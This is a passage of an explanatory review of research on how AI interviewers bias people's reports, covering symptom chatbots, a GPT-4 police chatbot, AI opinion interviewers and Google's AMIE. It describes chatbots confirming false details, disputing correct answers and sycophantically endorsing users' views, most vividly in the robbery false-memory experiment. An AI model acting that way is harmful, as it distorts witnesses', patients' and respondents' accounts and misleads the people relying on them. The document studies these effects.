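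Warmth may influence people even when they do not notice it. Participants' intention to follow the advice, and their confidence that they could, rose slightly faster with the empathetic chatbot than with the non-empathetic one. The difference was about 0.01 points a day on a five-point scale, which would add up to just under half a point over six weeks. This is weak evidence, because the study had only 13 people and the researchers tested many outcomes. In the Delft study, people noticed the warmth, but it made no measurable difference to their willingness. Neither study supports treating perceived empathy as evidence that a chatbot affects people's answers.

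A warm manner could also affect who stays long enough to answer. Of the 18 people whose dropout Li and colleagues examined, about nine had last talked to the non-empathetic version, six to the standard one and three to the empathetic one. This split could easily be due to chance. If it were real, a warm interviewer might record different average symptoms from a neutral one because it keeps people who would otherwise have left, even if nobody changes their answers.

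The coaching study measured exercise by asking people for their step counts. The reported counts rose by about 69 steps for each day in the study, whichever chatbot people used. One participant felt "pressured to do something" because the chatbot would ask again. That pressure could make a person walk more, or round the number up. The researchers asked people to have some way of tracking their steps, which leaves less room for inflated estimates, but people still entered the numbers themselves.

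Another participant had hesitated to give the chatbot negative feedback about its stress-relief exercises, "afraid that the bot would be mad at me". A program was supposed to remove this kind of fear. This is one person's remark, but it suggests that people can want to spare a chatbot's feelings as they would a person's. A patient who feels that way might also tell it that they are sleeping better than they are.

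## A chatbot that questions witnesses

Nobody could verify what people told HopeBot or Elli about their mood. Experiments with witnesses avoid this problem because everyone watches the same video and the researchers know what it shows. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used a video of a robbery to test whether a chatbot can make people remember things that never happened. One of the researchers was Elizabeth Loftus, who had run the study of headache questions half a century earlier.

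The researchers recruited 200 people online and showed them two and a half minutes of silent security-camera footage of an armed robbery in a shop. The participants then played a short game of Pac-Man, and the researchers randomly assigned 50 of them to each of four groups. One group was not questioned. Another answered 25 yes-or-no questions in an online survey. A third answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which waited for each reply and moved on. The last group answered them from a generative chatbot, which used GPT-4 to comment on each reply. The researchers introduced both chatbots as AI police chatbots.

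Twenty of the questions were ordinary, such as whether a security guard was present. Each of the other five included a false detail: a car, a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie or a tattoo. After another short break, everyone took a memory test with direct questions about these details, such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes), and anything above 4 counted as a false memory. About a week later, 194 of the 200 took the same test again.

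### How many false details people remembered

The table shows the average share of the five false details that people said they had seen.

| | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People who talked to the generative chatbot accepted an average of 1.8 out of five false details, or 36.4%. The paper sometimes wrongly describes this figure as the percentage of people the chatbot misled.

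People who weren't questioned still got 10.8% of the details wrong, so the generative chatbot added 25.6 percentage points on the first day. The misleading questions alone, asked in a survey, accounted for 10.8 of those points. Asking them in a chat window added another 5.2, which could easily be chance (p = 0.59). The remaining 9.6 points came from GPT-4's comments, since the two chatbots asked the same questions. That difference was significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers had registered the prediction in advance. But with 50 people per group, the true effect of the comments could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points.

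A week later, the rate of false memories had barely changed in the generative chatbot group but had risen in the survey and no-questioning groups. The difference between the chatbot and the survey shrank from 14.8 points to 7.6 and was no longer statistically significant, though the difference between the chatbot and no questioning still was. The false memories therefore lasted, but it is much less certain that the chatbot did more lasting harm than the badly worded survey.

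Oddly, false memories almost doubled among people whom nobody had misled. Chan and colleagues suggest that people confuse what they saw with what they later heard or imagined. The unquestioned group had come across the car and the tattoo in the first memory test, which may have been enough to create false memories of them. They may also have guessed more as their memory of the video faded.

The paper also reports that people were about twice as confident in their false memories after talking to the generative chatbot as after no questioning. On the first day, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 3 was 1.02 for the generative chatbot, 0.84 for the survey, 0.81 for the scripted chatbot and 0.48 for no questioning. The three questioned groups did not differ significantly from one another that day. After a week, the averages were 1.12, 0.78, 0.79 and 0.68, in the same order. Confidence in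 true memories was about the same in all four groups. The false-memory scores are hard to interpret because they mix how sure people were with how often they were wrong. Any answer that counts as a false memory scores at least 1, so an average below 1 must include zeros from people or answers without a false memory.

### How a car gets into the memory

One misleading question was whether there was a security camera "in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car". The robbers had come on foot, but the question presupposes a car, so a witness who answers either yes or no accepts that there was one.

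One participant said yes. The chatbot replied that this was correct and repeated that the robbers had dropped off a car there. It added that the camera had probably filmed the car and perhaps the robbers' faces, and called the participant's attention to detail "commendable".

The participant may only have been guessing about the camera, but a police system has now confirmed the guess, mentioned the car twice more and described a scene that is easy to imagine. When asked in the memory test whether the robbers arrived by car, the participant thinks of a car and has to work out whether it came from the video or the conversation. Psychologists call getting this wrong a source-monitoring error.

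Confirmation from human interviewers seems to work the same way. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* describes a type of experiment in which people watch a film clip and must then answer every question about it, even if they have to guess. Some questions have no true answer, such as what someone stole when nobody stole anything. Chan and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Zaragoza and others in which people were more likely to remember such invented answers as real if the interviewer had confirmed them.

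The generative chatbot also contradicted participants who were right. When it asked one participant about "the robber with the tattoo", the participant was not sure any robber had one. The chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have" and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it.

The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to call false answers "in line with the evidence" and to say that correct denials were "not consistent with what most people said". The 9.6 points therefore combine the effects of confirming errors and disputing correct denials, and the experiment cannot separate them. It also had no chatbot that gave a fixed reply such as "Correct", so the effect of GPT-4's fluent elaboration is unknown.

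Chan and colleagues partly blame sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with what users already believe. That explanation doesn't fit very well, because the model was following instructions, and a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with the participant who doubted the tattoo. Even without those instructions, though, a sycophantic chatbot could produce the first kind of exchange by asking a careless question and then endorsing whatever the person says.

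Some participants may have said yes because they trusted the police records, not because they remembered a tattoo. The test asked what they had seen, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. In either case, an investigator who relied on the answer would be misled.

Warmth doesn't seem to have been the main cause. How empathetic or trustworthy people found the AI did not predict how many false memories they had, but being less familiar with chatbots did. These are only correlations, and the researchers tested 17 possible predictors at once.

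### Whether anyone has repeated it

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment by late 2026. The closest follow-up is by largely the same researchers. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot produced significantly more of them than the summary did. This suggests that people are more likely to form false memories from a conversation than from reading, which the comparison between the scripted chatbot and the survey had left unclear. But this chatbot discussed an article rather than interviewing anyone, and the researchers had again designed it to mislead.

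Other teams have studied related situations. *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also used a robbery video, but its witnesses wrote their own statements with GPT's help. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI-written police report affects people's memory of an incident. Neither study replaces an independent replication of the robbery experiment.

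### Chatbots that nobody told to mislead

The robbery experiment shows how strongly a chatbot can amplify a suggestion, but not how often an ordinary AI interviewer makes one, because the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a newer model might be more persuasive or might refuse to give witnesses false feedback.

A chatbot can even improve a witness's memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), 90 people watched a one-minute video of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third described it to a chatbot, a third described it to a person, and a third did neither. The chatbot asked a fixed series of questions based on police guidance, without building rapport. A week later, a human interviewer questioned everyone in depth.

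| Average per person, one week later | Chatbot first | Person first | No early account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct details | 56.7 | 52.5 | 38.2 |
| Details with an error | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Invented details | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy | 88.9% | 89.9% | 85.2% |

People who had talked to the chatbot recalled almost 50% more correct details than those who had given no early account, and made hardly any more mistakes. (According to the paper's text, an early account reduced invented details, but the paper's averages contradict this.) An early chat with a program can therefore strengthen true memories when the program doesn't supply details of its own. People's confidence did not predict their accuracy, so a doctor or detective could not have used it to identify the reliable accounts.

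ChatCharlie's designers wrote its questions in advance. Two experiments on interviewing children found that a language model that writes its own questions is harder to keep neutral. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-3.5 or an untrained student question 78 children, aged six to eight, about a short video. The instructions warned about leading questions and asked for open ones, but 63% of ChatGPT's questions were closed, compared with 58% of the students', and only one of ChatGPT's 435 questions was fully open. The children gave about two false details each to ChatGPT and about three to the students, but ChatGPT asked half as many questions, and the number of false details per question did not differ significantly.

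Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, told GPT-4 Turbo never to ask leading questions and had it interview 16 simulated children about suspected abuse. It averaged 17.7 questions per interview of types that guidelines advise against, compared with 6.8 for professionals who had received feedback on their interviewing. Many such questions are closed, repetitive or unsuitable for a child without being suggestive, so these figures don't measure how often the interviewers made suggestions. GPT-4 Turbo drew out only 0.4 wrong details per interview, but it also drew out only 1.6 of the nine correct ones, while the professionals drew out 5.4. It was easily distracted, and one interview turned into a conversation about the film *Madagascar*.

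When the task was only to write the next question for an interview excerpt, GPT-4 did far better than psychologists, using an open invitation 68% of the time compared with their 5%. So the model could write good questions but didn't keep doing so during a conversation. Testing it on single questions is therefore a poor guide to how it will interview.

Friendliness doesn't necessarily make recall worse either. In *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026), either a language model or a human built rapport with children, who then all answered the same standard questions about an event. The children recalled the event more accurately after talking with the model. In a second experiment, where the interviewers wrote their own questions about the event, the model drew out more correct details per question but also more errors about central details.

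### From a robbery to a symptom

None of these witness studies included questions about health, so applying their findings to symptoms is an inference. The best support for that inference comes from experiments in which researchers gave people false feedback about their own symptoms.

In *Worsening of Self-Reported Symptoms Through Suggestive Feedback* (2020), 80 people rated how often they had various symptoms, and a fake computer program then showed them an "analysis" of their ratings. It reported four ratings correctly and raised two others, chosen at random, by two points. About two thirds of people accepted both false ratings, and most of these people made up explanations for them. When they filled in the checklist again, their ratings of the two inflated symptoms rose sharply, while their other ratings rose moderately. The researchers designed the study to minimise pressure to please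 a listener, so people had probably come to believe some of what the program told them.

An AI interviewer could do something similar by accident. If a patient says she gets dizzy "now and then" and the chatbot reads back "So you've been dizzy most days", she may well accept the summary and later remember it as her own estimate.

False feedback may raise people's symptom ratings more easily than it lowers them. In *Symptom Self-Reports Are Susceptible to Misinformation*, an interviewer misquoted two of each student's ratings, one too high and one too low. About 82% of the 60 students accepted the inflated rating and 67% accepted the deflated one, and the inflated ratings had a clearer effect on what they reported some days later. In a second experiment, researchers told 50 students that a slight majority of their peers regularly had certain symptoms. When the students repeated the checklist,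 their ratings of other symptoms fell, but their ratings of the symptoms they had been told about did not. A chatbot that reassures people by saying a complaint is very common might have the same effect.

People can also come to report whole events they had earlier denied. *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory* followed 213 soldiers who had received false information about an event during their deployment and said they had not experienced it. Seven months later, 55 of them (26%) reported that they had experienced it.

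Other parts of the robbery experiment probably apply less well to a chatbot that takes symptoms. The witnesses saw two and a half minutes of video once, while a patient may have had a bad knee for months and can bend it to check. The chatbot also usually has no records it could claim to be checking the answers against, and a patient knows this. The effect is therefore unlikely to be the same size, and would presumably be largest for symptoms that are vague, occasional and already over, such as a few dizzy spells last month.

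Praise did not increase false reports in the Detroit interviews, which is a reason not to blame approval alone. But praise such as "That's important" did not tell a woman that her answer was correct, and questions such as "Hay fever?" did not assume that she had the condition. Approval may cause most of its harm when the question has already supplied the answer, though no study has varied the approval and the type of question separately.

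A doctor who asks again may not catch a mistake that a chatbot's question introduced. Suppose a chatbot asks a tired patient whether she has to sit down "when the dizziness comes on", although she has never mentioned dizziness. She says "sometimes", and the chatbot tells her that this is very useful to know. When the doctor asks about dizziness a week later, she may say yes in good faith. The doctor would then have two reports of the symptom that both come from the chatbot's question.

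## AI interviewers that probe political opinions

The police chatbot misled witnesses because its designers told it to. Opinion researchers instead tell their AI interviewers to stay neutral and find out what people think. These interviewers can reach far more people than a human team could. According to Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation*, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, said in March 2026 that its AI interviewer had collected responses from nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries. If neutral questions can still change people's answers, a study of that size would repeat the effect in tens of thousands of interviews.

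These interviewers are appealing because they can probe adaptively, writing each follow-up question in response to what the person has just said. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with three hypothetical people who give the same anti-immigration answer on a survey scale. One worries about housing because she has struggled to find a flat. Another likes his immigrant colleagues but distinguishes "sustainable" from "excessive" immigration. The third has absorbed the view from her family without much thought. A few follow-up questions could reveal these differences, which the survey scale misses. But the third person hardly has an opinion of her own before the interview, so the questions might help to create one.

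### An experiment with five kinds of interview

Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, tested whether an AI interview changes the opinions it asks about. In December 2024 they recruited 2,243 American adults online. One question asked how much people agreed that undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally if they met certain requirements. Another asked whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the United States. Both were closed questions, with seven answers to choose from. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions:

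- the closed questions alone
- each closed question, then "Why do you hold this position on this issue?"
- each closed question, then an AI interview about it
- an AI interview about each issue, then the closed question
- the AI interviews alone

The AI had instructions not to ask leading questions or put words in people's mouths, and to ask at most three follow-up questions, one at a time. But it also had instructions to find out how strong each opinion was and whether counter-arguments might change the person's mind, and asking about this is not entirely neutral.

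After more questions about personality and politics, people answered the closed questions again. The researchers measured how extreme each answer was by its distance from the middle of the scale, so "somewhat agree" counted as 1 and "strongly agree" as 3. The table shows how the two groups that were asked follow-up questions differed from people who answered the closed questions alone.

| Difference from closed questions alone | Fixed "why" question | AI interview |
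|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer on immigration | +6 percentage points | +13 percentage points |
| Changed their answer on tariffs | +3 percentage points | +8 percentage points |
| Became more extreme on immigration | +0.057 steps | +0.064 steps |
| Became more extreme on tariffs | +0.024 steps | +0.045 steps |

People who discussed their answer with the AI became slightly more extreme on both issues. On immigration, the effect was about six extra steps toward the extremes for every 100 people, with a plausible range of about 1 to 12. The effect on tariffs was also statistically significant, but perhaps only barely. The paper reports an estimate of 0.045 with a lower limit of 0.02, which is oddly close to the estimate and may be a misprint for 0.002.

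### Whether the AI was responsible

The fixed "why" question and the AI had nearly the same effect on how extreme people's immigration answers were, with estimates only 0.007 steps apart. The AI's effect was statistically significant, and the question's was not quite. The reported ranges imply that the AI's effect could be anywhere from about 0.05 steps smaller than the question's to about 0.07 steps larger. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that explaining an opinion makes it more extreme, but hardly any that an AI makes it more extreme than a fixed written question would.

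Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) gives a different impression. It repeats the figures of 0.064 and 0.045 and concludes that the AI interview "actively shaped the opinions it was measuring", but leaves out the similar result for the "why" question. The study itself is still a working paper, and no later version with different figures seems to have appeared.

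The AI made more people change their answers than the "why" question did, by about 7 percentage points on immigration and 5 on tariffs. The reported ranges suggest that neither difference is due to chance. Most of these additional changes must have cancelled out, with some people becoming more moderate and others more extreme. On immigration, seven more people in every 100 changed their answer, but between them the 100 moved outwards by less than one additional step. A pollster who looked only at the average might not notice that the interview had changed anyone's answer.

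It is also unclear which feature of the AI interview unsettled participants. The AI adapted to what people said, but it also asked more questions. Judging by the reported hourly pay, people it interviewed typically spent about three and a half minutes longer on the survey than people who answered the "why" question. A form with three or four fixed follow-up questions might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't include one.

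Obvious bias by the AI seems unlikely to explain much. The researchers used another language model to check the transcripts, and it flagged about half of the interviews for breaking the instructions. In more than 95% of those, the AI had asked two questions at once. The check flagged the AI for correcting participants in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back against their opinions in about 5%, and closer review suggested that even these figures were too high. Four participants complained of bias or pushback, but the researchers could not find what had prompted the complaints. The check could still miss a slight slant in wording, which later work tries to detect by scoring leading questions.

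### Why explaining an opinion might change it

One possible way that follow-up questions might shift answers is by prompting people to recall more reasons. Austin and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that people answer pollsters from whatever considerations are on their mind rather than from a stored opinion. Suppose a man picks "somewhat agree" on immigration because he has just read about a shortage of farm workers. When the interviewer asks him to say more, he remembers a neighbour who has lived in the town for twenty years and a cousin's difficulties with paperwork. With three reasons instead of one, he now picks "agree".

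People in the AI interviews gave 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs than people who answered the "why" question, and they wrote more than twice as much. If people became more extreme because they came up with more reasons, the AI interviews should have had a clearly larger effect than the "why" question. They didn't, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule this explanation out.

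The other mechanism is justification. Once the man has said "somewhat agree", he may search mainly for reasons that support it and become surer of a position he chose casually. Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, had some people in the UK give reasons before they stated their opinions on six political issues, and found very limited effects on how stable or polarised those opinions were. That fits the justification account, because these people had no earlier answer to defend. It also fits the simpler view that giving reasons rarely affects opinions much.

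People who talked to the AI before answering the closed question gave answers on immigration that were 0.35 points more favourable on the seven-point scale than those of the other groups, with a plausible range from 0.13 to 0.57. They had not yet chosen an answer to defend, so retrieval seems a better explanation than justification. But this group also saw a different introduction to the closed question, which asked for a summary now that they had "thought it through". Talking to the AI first had no such effect on answers about tariffs, and nobody has explained why the two issues should differ.

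This shift may matter more to a pollster than the movement towards the extremes, because it raised average support for letting immigrants stay, whereas the extra changes after an AI interview largely cancelled out. A researcher can avoid the shift by asking the closed question before the conversation starts.

Fixed follow-up questions can unsettle people too. *The Effects of Open-Ended Probes on Closed Survey Questions in Web Surveys* (Hadler, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which open-ended follow-up questions made people more likely to abandon the survey or go back and change earlier answers. In most cases, the follow-ups did not affect how people dealt with the survey questions themselves. An AI interviewer may therefore be increasing an effect that surveys already had.

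Asking people whether the interviewer seemed neutral also doesn't show whether it influenced their answers. Wuttke and colleagues told their AI interviewer not to take a position, and the 571 Germans whose interviews they analysed rated it as fairly impartial. But everyone was interviewed before taking the survey, so the study can't show whether their opinions had changed. The Americans who talked to an AI were almost as satisfied with the survey as those who did not, although the AI had unsettled more of their answers.

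### When the chatbot proposes an answer

An interviewer can also influence the record through confirmation probes, which ask people to approve its interpretation of their answers. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, found that people often approve interpretations that seem to be wrong, even though they ought to know what they meant.

*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* describes an experiment by researchers at NORC, the organisation that reviewed the biases of human interviewers in 1953. In July 2024 they randomly assigned about 1,800 Americans to a survey with no follow-up questions, one in which a chatbot asked for more detail, or one in which it asked people to confirm how it had categorised their answers. The chatbot used a model from the GPT-3 family, which was already old. People in the confirmation group typed answers to questions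 about politics, the economy, their news source and their job. According to the paper's appendix, the chatbot's reply usually began "I interpreted your answer as generally being about", then named the category and asked whether it was correct.

Three human coders later sorted 100 of the answers to each question. The table shows how often respondents accepted the chatbot's category for their answer, and how often the coders agreed with it.

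| Question | Respondents accepted the category | Coders agreed with the category |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96% | 91% |
| Reasons for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Main source of news | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Of every 100 categories the chatbot proposed for people's reasons for their view of the economy, coders rejected 33 but respondents rejected only 4. If the coded sample was typical, respondents must have accepted at least 29 of the 33 that coders considered wrong. For news sources, the figure is at least 32 of 39.

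Acquiescence is a likely reason. Suppose a woman types that politicians only care about themselves, and the chatbot asks whether she means corporate power. That isn't quite what she meant, but the word "generally" in the question makes it hard to call it wrong, and "yes" takes one click. If she clicks "no", she has to choose from a list of 21 options. She may not expect this the first time, but by the next question she could easily have learned that disagreeing takes more work.

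The chatbot also proposed categories for answers that fit none of them. The coders put between 10% and 40% of answers under "none of the above", depending on the question, while fewer than 5% of respondents chose that option. Respondents who accepted the chatbot's first suggestion were never shown the "none of the above" option.

Some of the gap may arise because the coders had only the text. Someone who types "the six o'clock news" and accepts "local TV" knows which channel he watches, which the coders can't tell from his answer. This could partly explain the large gap for news sources. A better test would propose a wrong category to some people and count how many accept it.

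Barari and colleagues found that the popularity of each category was similar whether or not people had gone through confirmation probes, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.88. The survey's totals could therefore be roughly right while many individual records were wrong. That may be good enough for a poll, but it would be worse for a chatbot that summarizes a patient's symptoms and asks her to confirm them. Her doctor needs to know about her in particular, and would reasonably trust the summary more if she had approved it. The researchers suggest offering several possible categories instead of asking for a yes or no.

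Asking for more detail carried less of this risk because the chatbot usually did not propose an answer. It asked a follow-up question after at least 96% of people's answers. Their opinions became more specific and better explained, but no more complete or relevant. The interviews took about twice as long as those without follow-up questions, and 88 people dropped out, compared with 64 in the confirmation group and 43 in the group with no follow-up.

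### How many questions an AI asks

If follow-up questions can change opinions, the number an interviewer asks matters. For *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students in Copenhagen to a text interview with either an AI or a trained but inexpert human. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide, which covered times when students had needed help with their studies. The AI ran on a small model that the researchers hosted themselves.

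The AI took about 3 seconds to produce a question, and the human interviewers took about 39. Interviews with both typically lasted a little under half an hour, but students answered an average of 31 questions from the AI and 14 from a human. They wrote 65% more in total to the AI. Their answers to the AI were shorter (112 characters compared with 150), though that difference could be due to chance. Coders rated the answers about equally relevant, and there was no detectable difference in how specific they were, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for the human interviewers.

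The average of 31 questions partly reflects the interview guide's limit of 44. Of the 20 AI interviews, 7 reached that limit, so a different limit would have produced a different average. The number of questions also depends on the model. When Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5 with instructions that had worked for GPT-4o, it asked too many follow-up questions and the interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. Two research teams using different models could therefore give their interviewers identical instructions and still subject people to very different amounts of probing.

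In the Copenhagen study, five of the 20 students who talked to the AI skipped a total of 22 questions, while none of the 21 who talked to a human skipped any. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, or that the AI's later questions had become repetitive. The study's topic was not political, and it did not measure whether the students' views changed.

In the NORC experiment, most people accepted categories that the coders thought were wrong, which suggests that people who find it easy to refuse a machine don't necessarily find it easy to correct one. Skipping a question and clicking "yes" both take less effort than the alternative. An AI interviewer that makes people less embarrassed may do little about answers they give to avoid effort.

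### Approving comments from an AI interviewer

Some AI interviewers rarely probe and often just acknowledge answers. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a multimodal model, one that handles speech as well as text. It interviewed 15 students aloud about their use of AI tools and how AI might affect jobs. The researchers classified all 428 of the interviewer's turns. The interviewer asked for more detail about an answer in only 4.9% of them, and only acknowledged the answer in 27.1%. It also asked several questions at once in 28.7% of the turns that contained a question, despite instructions to ask one at a time.

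The interviewer often evaluated answers as it acknowledged them. In one interview, it endorsed within a few minutes both an optimistic and a pessimistic view of companies' use of AI. The student suggested that companies might use AI to simulate situations for training new employees. The interviewer praised the examples and added that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes", which the student had not said. It then asked about possible downsides. After the student described several, it replied "you're right" and added that AI could affect how many roles companies need.

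Zhang and colleagues distinguish approving of a person's effort from approving of their position. Saying "Those are great examples" encourages the student to keep talking, much as the Detroit interviewers' praise encouraged women to report illnesses. Saying that AI will improve accuracy is closer to what the police chatbot did, because the student may later repeat that claim as their own view. The interviewer often did both in the same turn.

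Nobody knows how much these comments affected the students' answers, because the study had no version of the interviewer without them, and 15 people would have been too few for a useful comparison. One student said the interviewer had "spun its own, I guess, bias". The older Dutch project gives some reason for concern, since respondents there were more likely to agree with sentiments that an intimate interviewer expressed. But an interviewer that endorses whatever it has just heard might make each person more confident in what they said first, including an opinion they had only been trying out, rather than push everyone in one direction.

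An experiment could test this by asking three groups the same questions and varying only the interviewer's comments. One group would receive neutral acknowledgements, another praise for effort, and the third agreement with their position. Austin and colleagues did not vary the AI interviewer's tone in their own experiment, but they call for research on how it affects answers.

### Opinions that form during the interview

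Asking a woman how many headaches she had last month can't change the number, and a diary could show whether she reported it correctly. But she may not have had a definite opinion on tariffs until someone asked. Austin and colleagues see no clear answer to whether a quick reply or a reply after an interview is someone's "true" attitude. If an interview changes her opinion, that is an interviewer effect, but it is elicitation bias only if she had a true opinion for the interview to distort.

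Which answer is better depends on what a researcher wants to know. Most voters will not spend several minutes explaining their views on tariffs to a chatbot before an election, so people who have done so become slightly less representative of everyone else. A government that wants to know what citizens would think after some reflection might prefer the later answer. Ordinary surveys can also influence what people say. Wuttke and colleagues point out that a list of answers can introduce ideas people did not already have in mind.

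Researchers can still test a changed opinion without knowing the true one. They can ask again after a month to see whether the change lasts, which the Ohio State experiment could not show because people gave both answers in one sitting. They can also check whether the new opinion predicts what people do. Wuttke and colleagues cite earlier work in which answers to an AI interviewer predicted behaviour six months later. Or they could assign people to one of two interviewers with neutral instructions but differently worded questions. If the two groups end up with different opinions, the wording has influenced those opinions beyond helping people reflect.

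Opinion surveys also include factual questions, such as what job someone has. The person's job and what they meant by their typed answer are both matters of fact, so a chatbot that assigns them to the wrong category has made an error, even if they approve the category.

Some questions about symptoms are partly questions of opinion. A patient may know how many nights she slept badly, but she has to judge how much her tiredness interferes with her life. If a chatbot keeps asking her why it is a problem, she may think of cancelled walks and a missed birthday, and change her rating from "moderate" to "severe" without being any more tired. The new rating could be better informed or inflated, and her doctor couldn't use a blood test to find out which. The doctor could more easily check the walks and the birthday, so it would help if the chatbot recorded those as well as the rating.

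## An AI that takes the medical history before a visit

In 2025, Google's chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) questioned 98 patients of a Boston primary care clinic before they saw a doctor, and the clinic sent the doctors what AMIE had recorded. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the research.

AMIE interviewed patients and also suggested possible diagnoses to them and their doctors, but it made no decisions. Doctors examined the patients, ordered tests and made the diagnoses, and a biased history could have affected any of those steps.

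### How the study worked

The study's preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), describes a text chat in five stages. First, AMIE built rapport and asked about the main complaint. Second, it asked about symptoms and medical history, choosing each question based on the diagnoses under consideration and the information still missing. Third, it tried to narrow down the diagnoses and summarised the information it had gathered so that the patient could correct it. Fourth, it presented some possible diagnoses in tentative wording. Fifth, it answered the patient's questions.

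A doctor watched every chat live through a shared screen, with their camera off. The doctor was told to stop the chat if anyone seemed in immediate danger, if the AI badly upset the patient, if the conversation might lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Right after the chat, the same doctor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made.

A different doctor saw the patient up to five days later. The clinic sent this doctor an automatic summary and the transcript, which included the possible diagnoses. AMIE had also written a plan for tests and treatment, but the researchers kept it from patients and doctors.

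Of the 114 patients who started a chat, 100 finished it, and 98 of those kept their appointment. The supervising doctors did not stop any of the 100 chats, but with so few chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%.

The preprint reports that the supervisors stepped in three times to add or correct information, including once when AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the published version, the supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that a doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and made the patient anxious.

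These safety rules were not meant to catch elicitation bias. If AMIE's questions had led someone to describe moderate back pain as severe, the supervisor would have had no reason to stop the chat and might not have noticed.

### How good the diagnoses were

Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's records. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). It was among the first three suggestions for 73 patients and the first for 55.

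The final diagnoses were not fully independent of AMIE, because the treating doctors could read its list first. A scan, blood test or other test confirmed the diagnosis for 46 patients. The other 52 diagnoses rested on a doctor's judgment, and AMIE tended to be more accurate in that group, though the difference was not significant. Some doctors may have been following AMIE's suggestions, or the untested complaints may have been easier to recognise.

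Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the treating doctors, without knowing which were which. They rated the diagnoses about equally good and the plans about equally safe, but found the treating doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the treating doctors could examine patients and see their records, and they also had AMIE's transcript.

A correct diagnosis is weak evidence that the history was accurate. A patient with a sinus infection could get the right diagnosis whether she called her headache mild or unbearable, but calling it unbearable might get her stronger painkillers or a scan.

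### What the study can show about disclosure

The study shows that patients will give a chatbot enough detail for a reasonable list of diagnoses. But all the patients talked to AMIE, so it can't show whether they disclosed more, or more accurately, than they would have to a nurse or on a paper form. The study also had no independent record of their symptoms to check their answers against.

The title of Google's announcement, Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026), is hard to justify with this study design. Ten doctors said in interviews that they could build rapport more quickly and that patients arrived better prepared, but nobody measured either in similar visits without AMIE.

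The patients also knew that a doctor was watching. People who believed a human was controlling SimSensei, the animated interviewer, were more afraid of its disapproval, so the doctor's presence may have reduced AMIE's advantage as a machine listener. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. Patients might say more about drinking or sex to a version without a live supervisor, but we can't tell from this study.

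The researchers excluded people who had booked a visit about their mental health, because nobody had tested AMIE on psychiatric problems. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed many of the people for whom embarrassment and a sympathetic manner would matter most.

Two patients got past this screening. The clinic's records gave one reason for their visit, but they wanted to discuss something else, involving a pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. This came out during the chat, and the researchers then had to exclude them. This is the closest the study comes to a finding about disclosure. It may mean people tell a chatbot things they did not want to tell the clinic's staff when booking, but both patients might have told the doctor anyway.

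Many of the twenty patients interviewed described AMIE as empathetic and said it made them feel understood and validated, without the intimidation or pressure they often felt in clinics. Some of the supervising doctors raised the risk of "over-validating health anxiety", a hypothetical concern that the study did not test. A patient who is afraid of heart disease, for instance, might mention every flutter if she gets a kind reply each time.

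### What doctors miss without a chatbot

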